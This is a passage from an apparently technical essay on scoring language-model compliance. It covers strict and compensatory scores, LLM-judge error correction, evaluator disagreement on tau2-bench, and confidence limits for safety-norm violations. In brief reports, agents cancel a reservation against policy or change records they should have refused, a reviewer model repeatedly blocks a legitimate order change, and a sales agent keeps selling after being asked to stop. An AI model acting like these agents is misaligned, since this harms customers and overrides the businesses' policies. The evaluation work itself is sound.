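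Kroc and Olvera Astivia also proved a theorem about tests with many scales, and concluded from it that such tests eventually lose all power to tell those who should pass from those who shouldn't. The theorem concerns people whose scores are close to the mean on every scale. Let $X_1,\dots,X_d$ be normally distributed scores with means $\mu_i$, and let $D$ be the distance of a person's scores from the means, adjusted for the correlations between scales. Define

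$$q = P(D\le c), \qquad p = P\big(|X_i-\mu_i|\le c_i \text{ for every } i\big).$$

With two uncorrelated scales, $q$ is the probability of falling in a circle around the mean, and $p$ is the probability of falling in a rectangle. By the theorem, $q/p$ tends to zero as the number of scales grows, provided the cutoffs $c_i$ tend neither to zero nor to infinity and the correlations stay below some limit less than 1. In high dimensions, almost everyone inside the box is therefore outside the ball.

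Kroc and Olvera Astivia treat people outside the ball as unreliably classified, but those people aren't necessarily close to a cutoff. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated scales with cutoffs two standard deviations on either side of the mean. A person who scores 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on every scale is at a distance of $\sqrt{10\times0.9^2}$, or about 2.8, from the center, which is outside a ball of radius 2. Yet each score is 1.1 standard deviations from the nearest cutoff. By the theorem's measure, about 92% of the people inside the box are unreliably classified, but only 24% are within 0.2 standard deviations of a cutoff.

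The theorem is even less applicable to pass marks. A norm's pass mark is one-sided, since a model can't fail by being too good at protecting data. A model far above every pass mark would be far from the mean, and so outside the ball, even though its pass is the most secure. Kroc and Olvera Astivia state that their conclusions also hold for one-sided cutoffs, but they don't prove it.

For $K$ uncorrelated scales, the share of people whose result is close to changing is $\Phi(1.2)^K-\Phi(0.8)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

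| Scales | Pass every cutoff | Close to changing, among everyone | Close to changing, among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 71% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 42% | 24% | 28% |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 48% |
| 20 | 3% | 8% | 73% |

Among everyone, the share classified unreliably peaks at 24% with six scales and then falls, because more and more people clearly fail at least one scale. The claim that nearly everyone becomes unreliably classified is therefore wrong for one-sided cutoffs. It is closer to true for those who pass, because someone who has cleared 20 cutoffs has probably barely cleared at least one of them. A model that clears 20 cutoffs deserves similar caution if its pass rates are spread around them in this way, but much less if it clears them all by a wide margin.

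### "And", "or" and "mean" rules

Schools face a similar choice when they use several tests to select pupils for gifted programmes. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares rules that require a high score on every test ("and"), on at least one test ("or"), or on average ("mean"). It examines how each rule affects the number of pupils selected, how much those pupils differ in ability, and how well the selection works.

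The number of pupils selected can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose two tests have normally distributed scores, and the cutoff on each is the score that the top 10% reach. If the tests are uncorrelated, the "and" rule selects 1% of pupils, the "or" rule selects 19%, and applying the same cutoff to the average selects 3.5%. If the tests are perfectly correlated, all three rules select the same 10%. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the tests measure different things, which is also when there is the best reason to require a minimum on each.

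*A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007), a University of Maryland dissertation, presents a way to estimate how often such rules give wrong or inconsistent results. The method fits a statistical model to the scores, simulates new scores from it, and compares the resulting decisions with those that error-free scores would produce. It works for any combination of rules. Douglas and Mislevy later published it as a journal article, *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (2010).

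In Douglas's simulations, adding up the scores worked consistently well in almost all conditions. "And" and "or" rules often showed opposite results, and combining closely related tests made decisions more reliable. These results are a good argument for compensatory rules when measurement error is the main concern. But a reliable rule can still be the wrong one, because if the shop averaged privacy with three formatting norms, it might consistently approve a model that leaks data.

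Möltner and colleagues applied this method to the three medical exams at Heidelberg, all of which students had to pass. They estimated that 23 of every 1,000 students fell below the required standard in at least one subject. The exams would fail 19 of these 23, but also about 34 students who met the standard, so only 36% of the students who failed would deserve to. This percentage is low mostly because so few students were below the standard. The 34 students who would fail wrongly are only 3.5% of those who met it.

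Requiring students to pass all three Heidelberg exams gave a more consistent result than any single exam did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two equivalent sets of all three exams would agree at 0.47, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 for the individual exams. These results don't support testing specialists' frequent warning that the least reliable part controls the result when students have to pass every part.

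Resits had a much larger effect. Students could repeat each exam twice. If their knowledge didn't improve in between, more than half of those below the standard would eventually pass, and almost no competent students would fail. Levy and colleagues count a web agent as successful if any of three attempts succeeds, which is lenient in the same way. This rule suits a user who can check the attempts and choose the best, but it is a poor test of whether an agent reliably follows a policy.

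### Testing whether every norm clears its bar

An observed pass rate above the bar doesn't show that the true pass rate is above it. If a model's true rate is exactly at the bar, chance puts the observed rate above it about half the time. To show that a model clears every bar, an evaluator therefore needs a statistical test that allows for chance.

The intersection-union test checks whether a model clears the bar on every norm, without any correction for the number of norms. Berger (1980) proposed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that have to meet several standards. The null hypothesis, which the evaluator tries to reject, is that the model is at or below the bar on at least one norm. The evaluator tests each norm separately at the ordinary significance level $\alpha$, often 5%, and concludes that the model clears every bar only if all the tests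 pass.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose the model doesn't clear the bar on norm $j$. The evaluator can wrongly approve the model only if every test passes, including the one for norm $j$, so

$$P(\text{all tests pass}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le \alpha.$$

Corrections for multiple tests are necessary when passing any one test counts as success. The FDA calculates that a drug with no effect has a 22% chance of appearing to improve at least one of ten independent outcomes if each test has a 2.5% error rate. When a model must pass every test, adding tests doesn't give a bad model more ways to succeed.

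The proof also holds regardless of how the norms are related. One of Berger's examples is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Modelling all nine measurements together would be very difficult, but testing each one separately is fairly easy. Berger also shows that, under some further conditions, no other test in a reasonable class is more likely to accept a product that meets every standard.

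The price is lower power, meaning a lower chance of approving a model that really does clear every bar. Suppose the shop has five norms with a bar of 95% each and checks 260 responses per norm. To pass at the 5% level, the model can have at most seven violations of each norm. A model with a true pass rate just under 98% has about an 80% chance of passing each test. If the five test results are independent, its chance of passing them all is

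$$0.8^5 = 32.8\%.$$

If the model always passes or fails all five tests together, its chance of passing them all is 80%. If the results are as weakly related as those on Vasileva's formatting constraints, the chance will be close to 33%, so a model that deserves approval would fail about two times in three.

More data can restore the lost power. To have an 80% chance of passing all five independent tests, the model needs a 95.6% chance of passing each one. This takes roughly 460 responses per norm instead of 260. If a norm applies to only 5% of ordinary conversations, the shop would have to collect about 9,200 conversations or write prompts to which the norm applies.

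Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) argue in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* that the FDA's approach can be stricter than necessary. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent outcomes, the chance that it passes both tests at the 2.5% level is only 0.06%. Relaxing each test to the 15.8% level would raise the chance of a mistaken approval to the intended 2.5% and make it much easier to approve drugs that work. They accept that this would no longer give the usual assurance about each outcome separately, which is why the FDA rejects such adjustments.

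The adjustment assumes that a bad drug is bad in every respect. Berger shows that the hardest case is a product that just misses one standard and does very well on all the others. For five independent norms and an overall error rate of 5%, the same adjustment would set the significance level for each norm at $0.05^{1/5}$, or about 55%. A model that almost always satisfied four norms but was exactly at the threshold on privacy would then have about a 55% chance of approval, compared with 5% under the intersection-union test.

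## How do grading errors change a strict score?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the judge is right. Real judges make mistakes, and under strict scoring one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole response. An error rate of a few percent per constraint can shift the strict score by ten or twenty points in either direction.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can fail a constraint that the response satisfies, or pass one that it violates. In this section, $a$ is the probability of the first mistake and $b$ the probability of the second. If a response satisfies a constraint with probability $p$, the judge can record a pass in two ways. Either the constraint holds and the judge recognises this, with probability $p(1-a)$, or the response violates it and the judge misses the violation, with probability $(1-p)b$. If violations and errors are all independent, the observed strict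 score for $K$ constraints is

$$S_{\text{obs}} = \prod_{j=1}^{K}\big[p_j(1-a_j)+(1-p_j)\,b_j\big].$$

Suppose a perfect model faces ten constraints and the judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied ones. The per-constraint score is 97%, but the strict score is $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. Now suppose another model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, and its judge never fails a satisfied constraint but misses half of all violations. The judge passes each constraint 97.5% of the time, so the measured strict score is 78%. This is higher than the perfect model's score, although the second model's true strict score is only 60%.

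The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If the second judge also failed 2.6% of satisfied constraints, the strict score would be the correct 60%, but about 28% of responses would get the wrong result, half wrongly passed and half wrongly failed. This would be a serious problem for the online shop if it used the verdicts to decide which replies to send.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured grading errors using short science answers built from known statements, so the right verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. It passed 10.4% of the items that were missing and failed 0.1% of those that were present. These errors raised the per-constraint score from about 55% to 60% and the number of answers graded as perfect from six to nine.

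### Errors in the same response

Wrongly failed constraints lower the strict score less when the judge's errors tend to occur in the same responses. For a model that meets all ten constraints in every response, a judge that wrongly fails 3% of constraints gives a strict score of 97% if all the errors fall in the same responses, and 70% if no response has more than one.

Missed violations raise a strict score, but a response with four violations still fails if the judge catches any one of them. If the judge misses each violation half the time and the misses are independent, the response passes one time in 16. If the judge either catches all four or misses all four, it passes half the time. Clustered misses therefore inflate the score most for models whose violations also cluster in the same responses.

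Errors clustered in Zhu's data. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, whereas independent errors would have given 0.47. The average correlation between errors on two items was only 0.063, about as weak as the correlations Vasileva found between constraints.

One possible cause is that a judge often checks all the constraints in a single call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria on the list, even for the same response. Human markers have a related problem, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses judges that consider one criterion at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that language models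 show a stronger halo effect than people when marking essays, but leaves the question open.

### Correcting the score with labelled examples

If people label a sample of responses, an evaluator can estimate $a$ and $b$ and work backwards from the observed pass rate $p_{\text{obs}}$ to the true one:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-b}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. For the judge that misses half of all violations, the correction turns 97.5% back into $(0.975-0.5)/0.5$, or 95%.

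Estimating $b$ requires labelled violations, which a good model rarely produces. Among 200 labelled responses, a norm with a 95% pass rate has about ten violations. If the judge misses five of them, $b$ could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The corrected pass rate then ranges from 87% to 97%, and the strict score for ten such norms ranges from 24% to 73%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one dataset had three negative labels and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. An evaluator may therefore have to write prompts that provoke rare violations of a safety norm to find out how many the judge misses.

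Grading error rates can also differ between constraints. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so applying the same correction to every constraint would be wrong for most of them.

Correcting each norm's pass rate and multiplying the results gives the right strict score only if violations are independent. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by labelling whole responses as passes or fails and correcting the strict score directly. But the error rates for whole responses depend on the model being graded. The judge that misses half of all violations passes 44% of the flawed responses from a model with $p=0.95$ but 27% of those from a model with $p=0.8$, because the second model's flawed responses usually contain more violations. Using the first model's error rate to correct the second model's score would give a strict score of −17%.

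The labels should therefore come from the model under evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses a method of this kind, PPI++, which for a strict score takes the form

$$\hat S = S_{\text{people}}+\lambda\,\big(S_{\text{judge, all}}-S_{\text{judge, labelled}}\big).$$

Suppose people pass 60% of 200 labelled responses and the judge passes 78% of the same ones. If the judge passes 76% of a much larger set, the estimate with $\lambda=1$ is $60+76-78$, or 58%. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with people's gets little weight.

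### How accurate judges are on single constraints

Human annotators marked 555 of the 653 constraints in MCJudgeBench as "yes" and the rest as "partial" or "no", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning. Only three of the 11 configurations beat 85.0%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

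Accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of how well a judge finds violations. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms on each label and weights the three labels equally. Always answering "yes" would score 0.31 on this measure, while the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64. They were best at recognising "yes", less good at "no", and worst at "partial". Most judges labelled "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial". If "partial" counts as a failure, those errors are missed violations.

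A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same constraint. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with some randomness, the share of constraints whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it raised Haiku's share of changed verdicts to 14.1%.

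*ComplexIF* used three judges to grade the same responses to tasks about tone and audience. The average strict score over 14 models was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. A task has about five items that need a language model to judge them, so a difference of around two percentage points in how often the judges pass each item would be enough to explain the seven-point gap. That gap is much larger than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so scores from different judges can't show which of those two models is better.

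Any two of these judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the items they graded, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance because they passed about 90% of items. *ComplexIF* doesn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so we don't know which judge was most accurate.

### Explicit thresholds

Judges sometimes disagree because a constraint doesn't specify what counts as satisfying it. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 334 university-level science problems with constraints such as stating units or checking boundary conditions. Programs check compliance where possible, and two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, check the rest. At first, GPT-5.1 gave a compliance rate of 68.7% and Gemini 88.0%. After the researchers added explicit thresholds to the judges' instructions, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%, narrowing the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3.

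In one biology problem, an answer used $S_1$ and $S_2$ for two amounts of a substrate, and the judges disagreed about whether a general definition of the substrate symbol covered both. The revised instructions settle this by requiring a meaning and a unit for every symbol, unless the answer explains how the numbered symbols relate to the general one.

The smaller gap shows that the judges became similarly strict overall, but they could still disagree about individual answers or agree on a threshold that scientists would reject. Su and colleagues also pass a constraint only if both judges pass it, which catches more violations than using one judge but wrongly fails more satisfied constraints. If each judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied constraints independently, a model that always satisfies all ten constraints would score 54% under this rule and 74% with one judge.

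### Four evaluators on tau2-bench

Judging is harder when the constraint is a company's whole policy. In tau2-bench, an AI agent talks with a simulated customer and can change database records, but must follow a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four ways of scoring 2,160 of these conversations, in which GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini handled airline and retail requests.

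The first evaluator is the benchmark's own score, which compares the final database with the correct one. The second is GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the transcript, and the third is the same model with the policy added to its prompt. The fourth, the "boundary evaluator", is a simple program that checks whether the agent changed a record when the task required a change and changed none when the task didn't.

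As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own score in only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. A very consistent judge can therefore still be a poor substitute for checking the outcome.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change or not change the records. Im then weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations.

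The table compares the evaluators' judgments with these labels. The first two columns give the error rates $a$ and $b$, converted from Im's figures, for judging whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last column gives agreement with the human labels on policy compliance. The language models read the full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Correct conversations failed ($a$) | Incorrect conversations passed ($b$) | Agreement on policy compliance |
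|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2% | 89% | 0.680 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0% | 89% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 77% | 0.667 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 8% | 79% | 0.666 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 30% | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 74% | 0% | 0.460 |
| Boundary evaluator | 3% | 50% | 0.595 |
| Benchmark's own score | 20% | 16% | 0.653 |
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0.688 |

GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly everything. Correcting its pass rate would mean dividing by $1-a-b$, about 0.09, which would multiply any sampling error by about 11. Adding the policy barely affected the two weaker models, but it made the strongest one, GPT-5.6 Sol, far too strict. Sol failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct on all three questions, compared with 11 without the policy.

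On policy compliance, no evaluator beat the baseline of calling every conversation compliant, which agreed with the human labels 68.8% of the time. With only 120 labelled conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from 59.1% to 77.6%, so most of the evaluators may be no worse than the baseline. A judge that only matches the baseline can still be useful, because it may catch violations that the baseline always misses, along with an equal number of false alarms.

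The human labels were uncertain too. The two annotators at first agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of conversations. They then met and decided to count a conversation as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had corrected its own mistakes before then. After relabelling everything, they agreed on 74.2%. But both now answered "compliant" more often, so the agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to 63%.

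After correction for chance, the annotators' agreement was therefore about 0.31 out of 1 both times. The annotators of MCJudgeBench, who checked much narrower constraints, scored 0.88 on a similar scale. Im and the colleague settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, but Im doesn't rank the evaluators on policy compliance because the labels are so uncertain.

The judges also missed serious violations. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed a record when it should have refused. In one, it cancelled a reservation against the policy, and the conversation ended politely. GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 or 11 of these 11 conversations, depending on its input. Sol passed six when it wasn't given the policy and none when it was.

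The boundary evaluator caught all 11 by definition, because they are the cases in which the agent made an unexpected change, which is what the evaluator checks for. A fairer test is the full set of 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the records. The evaluator caught only 24 of those, mostly because it can't check whether an expected change had the right content or came at the right time.

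Wrong verdicts can also result from missing evidence. Im tested safeguards in which a model reviewed each change before the agent made it. In one conversation, the reviewer rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of the order record, but the software had cut the record off after 800 characters.

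### Turning policies into checks

Im proposes splitting policy compliance into one predicate per clause, a yes-or-no test that a program can apply to the events in the log. For example, if the shop's policy allows a refund only after the courier has marked the parcel as lost, a program can check each refund in the log for an earlier "lost" entry for the same parcel. Im doesn't build these checks for tau2-bench and describes building them as the main open problem.

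Other researchers have built similar checks, mostly to control agents while they work. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model translates this into a rule that checks each window's position and requires the assistant to close those above the limit. If the system can't validate the action a rule requires, the rule becomes advisory. *VIGIL* (2026) similarly marks a rule as "Unsupported" if nothing in the log corresponds to it.

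Translating a policy into rules can leave clauses out or get them wrong. Leaving out a clause has the same effect as using a judge that misses every violation of it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks that the rules cover every relevant requirement. It also has a model describe each rule in words without seeing the original clause, then compares the description with the clause. The checks in *NOMOS* (2026) covered 16 clauses of one policy and 11 of another. A language model with the full policy flagged 14 further changes that had passed these checks, including one where the agent hadn't recalculated a price.

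Clauses about permissions, amounts and the order of events are the easiest to translate into predicates. Norms are hard to translate if they depend on what words mean, such as a ban on personalised medical advice, or on facts the log doesn't contain, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling is true. It's also hard to write a predicate for what an agent should have done in a situation the policy doesn't describe. Im recommends keeping such norms separate and stating explicitly what it takes to interpret them. *Sapien* (2026) similarly uses programs to check most conditions and gives the rest to a language model with a narrow question.

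Translating even some constraints into programs can make a strict score much more accurate. If a judge wrongly fails each of ten constraints 3% of the time, a perfect model scores 74%, but it scores 91% if programs check seven of them without error. The shop's privacy norm would need both a program and a judge. A program could search each reply for the names and addresses of other customers in the courier's log, which would have caught the disclosure of Mr Reyes's address. But it would miss a reply that told the customer her lamp had gone to "the man in the corner house who ordered the same one".

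## How should compliance with safety norms be aggregated?

Suppose the online shop is choosing between two language models and tests both on the same 300 prompts. Each prompt has the four requirements from before, and each courier's log mentions another customer, so every reply could violate the privacy norm. Model A has a strict score of 82% and discloses personal data in 12 replies. Model B has a strict score of 74% and never discloses any. If the shop ranked the models by strict score, it would choose A.

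The scheme proposed below would lead it to choose B. Evaluators already use most of the scheme's parts, but the scheme as a whole is not an established method.

1. For each norm, report the number of violations, the exposure and an upper confidence limit on the violation rate.
2. Name the hard norms before testing, and require the model to clear a separate bar on each.
3. Summarise the remaining constraints in a compensatory score.
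4. Give a strict score only for a fixed set and number of constraints, next to the per-constraint score and the strict score expected if failures were independent.
5. Calculate margins of error by prompt, and run some prompts more than once.

### Violations, exposure and upper limits

A clean record is reassuring only if the model had many opportunities to spoil it. If a model violates a norm at rate $u$, independently each time, its chance of getting through $n$ exposures without a violation is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

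$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Model B had no violations in 300 exposures, so the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.99%. If only 20 of the prompts had mentioned another customer, zero violations would have been compatible with a rate as high as 14%.

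For model A, the upper limit is 6.4%, the violation rate at which there would be a 5% chance of 12 or fewer violations in 300. The difference between the models is very unlikely to be luck, because if both had the same violation rate, the chance that all 12 violations would be A's is about 0.02%. The strict scores alone show only that A violates the privacy norm in at most 18% of its replies and B in at most 26%, which makes B look like the riskier choice.

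The table shows Kaur's calculations of how many clean exposures are needed for three limits. The last column assumes that the shop tests on ordinary conversations and that the norm applies to 5% of them.

| To show a violation rate below | Exposures without a violation | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 600,000 |

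The shop needs this many exposures for each norm, although one conversation can count towards several norms if they all apply to it.

Publishing the counts of failures and trials takes almost no extra work, because an evaluator already has them. But when Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading AI models, only one harm rate came with exact counts of both.

The report should also state how many verdicts are missing. *AgentBoundary* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that use software tools, excludes responses without a valid verdict from the pass rate and reports the share of valid verdicts separately. If the judge had returned no verdict on 30 of model B's replies, the upper limit would rise to 1.1%, and it would rise further if those replies were the difficult ones. Violations that the judge misses matter even more. If it misses half of them, 299 clean verdicts show only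 that the true rate is below about 2%, so the evaluator has to correct for the judge's errors or test twice as many replies.

The exposures also have to resemble the situations in which the norm matters. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tested eight language models on sales rules. The models complied at least 90% of the time when a single question asked them to apply a rule, but only 3% to 17% of runs succeeded when they had to follow the same rule through a sales conversation while using software tools. Success also required a safe ending, so rule-breaking explains only part of the gap. In one run, GPT-5 mini offered again to check a list of fees after the customer had asked it to stop selling. A set of 299 quiz questions about data protection would therefore be poor evidence of what a model does with a courier's log.

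### Hard norms and their bars

An evaluator who chooses the hard norms after seeing the results may be tempted to treat whatever the favoured model got wrong as secondary. Qin and Zhao avoid this by fixing the hard rules in a policy file before any model runs. A language model reads the conversations and proposes violations, each with an exact quotation, but it cannot change which rules are hard. *SOCpilot* (2026), an evaluation of language models that help security teams respond to incidents, also fixes its policy rules and main outcomes in advance and treats any later change as a separate evaluation.

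The bar should depend on how much harm the organisation will accept. Suppose the shop expects 100,000 conversations a year, of which 5,000 involve another customer's data. A bar of 1% would allow up to 50 disclosures a year. If the shop can accept at most five, the bar has to be 0.1%, and model B's 300 clean replies are far too few to show that it meets that bar.

A model passes if the upper limit on its violation rate is below the bar, and fails if the corresponding lower limit is above the bar. Otherwise the result is undecided. Model A's lower limit is 2.3%, so it fails a bar of 1%. A third model with one violation in 300 exposures would have an upper limit of about 1.6% and a lower limit close to zero, so its result would be undecided. The shop shouldn't deploy that model on this evidence, but it would be wrong to report that it failed.

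A rule that allows no violations can reject good models. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of passing a test of 299 exposures. If the shop instead plans 473 exposures and allows one violation, the same model has a 92% chance of passing, while a model exactly at the limit still has only a 5% chance. The shop has to choose the plan before testing, because starting with 299 exposures and adding the other 174 only after seeing a violation raises the chance of approving a model exactly at the limit to 7.6%.

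The list of hard norms should also be short because, as with the intersection-union test, each extra bar makes a good model more likely to fail. Calling every norm hard would bring back the main problem with strict scoring. Under the 473-exposure plan, a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% on every norm has a 65% chance of clearing five independent bars and an 18% chance of clearing 20.

A person should check every reply that the judge flags for violating a hard norm. For model A, that would mean reading 12 replies, a small effort to avoid rejecting a good model over a false alarm. This check doesn't reveal violations the judge missed, so someone also has to read a sample of the replies it passed.

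### The remaining constraints

The shop's other three requirements are the word limit, the delivery date and the case number. A compensatory score for them is the weighted average of their pass rates,

$$C = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where the sum covers only the norms that aren't hard, and the weights $w_j$ are public. Suppose model A satisfies the three requirements in 92%, 98% and 95% of its replies, and model B in 83%, 97% and 91%. With equal weights, A scores 95.0% and B scores 90.3%.

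An average keeps most of the information in the verdicts, and leaving privacy out of it prevents good formatting from offsetting a leak. The average is also low for models that are safe only because they do nothing. A model that told every customer "I can't help with that" would pass the privacy requirement, but the word limit is the only averaged constraint it would meet, so it would score 33%.

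Including privacy in the average would work only if privacy had an extreme weight. Model A satisfies the privacy norm 96% of the time and model B 100%. Privacy would need more than 54% of the total weight for B to score higher, and that minimum would change with every new pair of models. A separate bar for privacy is easier to explain, and the shop can set it without knowing how the models will perform.

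### The strict score in context

A strict score is still worth reporting, because each customer wants everything in the reply she gets to be right. But it can only be used to compare models that face the same constraints, since each added constraint tends to lower it.

If model A's failures were independent, its expected strict score would be

$$0.92\times0.98\times0.95\times0.96 = 82.2\%,$$

which is almost exactly its actual score. The pass rates have to come from the same prompts as the strict score. An actual score well above the expected one would have suggested that many of A's violations had a common cause.

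The full comparison looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations in 300 exposures | 12 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on the violation rate | 6.4% | 0.99% |
| Result with a bar of 1% | Failed | Cleared |
| Word limit | 92% | 83% |
| Delivery date | 98% | 97% |
| Case number | 95% | 91% |
| Compensatory score for these three | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Strict score, four constraints | 82.0% | 74.0% |
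| Per-constraint score, four constraints | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| Strict score expected under independence | 82.2% | 73.3% |

Model A is better on every line except those about privacy, so it will score higher on any single measure that combines the four requirements in the usual way. Its advantage comes largely from the word limit, which a program could enforce by requesting a shorter reply before the customer sees anything. If the shop accepts a violation rate of up to 1%, it should choose B. If its limit is 0.1%, it can reject A but needs more evidence before approving B.

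### Prompts and repeat runs

The upper limits above assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 exposures had instead come from 60 prompts run five times each. If a model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the repeat runs add no information, and model B has effectively had no violations in 60 trials. Its upper limit is then 4.9% instead of 0.99%.

The cautious approach is to count the prompts for which at least one reply violates the norm. The share of such prompts can't be lower than the share of replies that violate the norm, so an upper limit on the share of prompts is also an upper limit on the share of replies.

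Prompts that are variations on one idea need similar treatment. Qin and Zhao wrote their 2,016 pairs of test items from only 42 basic scenarios, with 48 wordings each, and they warn that margins of error have to reflect this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them, which reduces 670 responses to 52 independent units in one analysis.

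An evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate the margin of error for the compensatory and strict scores. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent AI agents break workplace rules, draws 97 scenarios at random from its 97, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives this margin. Drawing whole scenarios keeps related tasks together. A clean record needs the formula based on $n$ instead, because every draw from replies without violations is also free of violations, and the bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%.

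Readers can't make any of these adjustments if a report mixes its units. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is more useful because users receive individual responses.

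Money is usually better spent on new prompts than on repeat runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent made the margins of error for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct margins by at most 23%, because a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. They recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the variation between runs, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

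Safety decisions may vary more between runs than programming results do. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received responses with more than one label (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Some of these differences were errors by the judge, but a single run can clearly miss a harmful request that the model sometimes helps with. The shop could run all 300 prompts once, then run 50 of them twice more to see how much its own results vary.

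### Existing designs

Several researchers have already moved away from treating all constraints alike. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, create office tasks for training AI agents, such as closing a payroll, with a median of 30 criteria per task. They sort the criteria into groups and mark some as essential. If $p_g$ is the share of criteria satisfied in group $g$, $E_g$ is the set of essential criteria in that group, and $m_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, the group scores

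$$s_g = p_g\prod_{i\in E_g} m_i.$$

One failed essential criterion therefore removes all the credit for its group, but doesn't affect the other groups. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. A criterion earns no credit if another criterion it depends on fails. A required change also earns none if it was already in place before the agent started, much as a norm shouldn't count where it doesn't apply.

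This is stricter than an ordinary average, but meeting other requirements can still offset a serious failure because groups marked as critical have at most half of the total weight. If the shop put privacy in a critical group with half the weight and its other requirements in a second group, the reply that disclosed Mr Reyes's address would score 50%. A reply that protected his data but met none of the other requirements would also score 50%. Over the 300 prompts, model A would average 95.5% and model B 95.2%.

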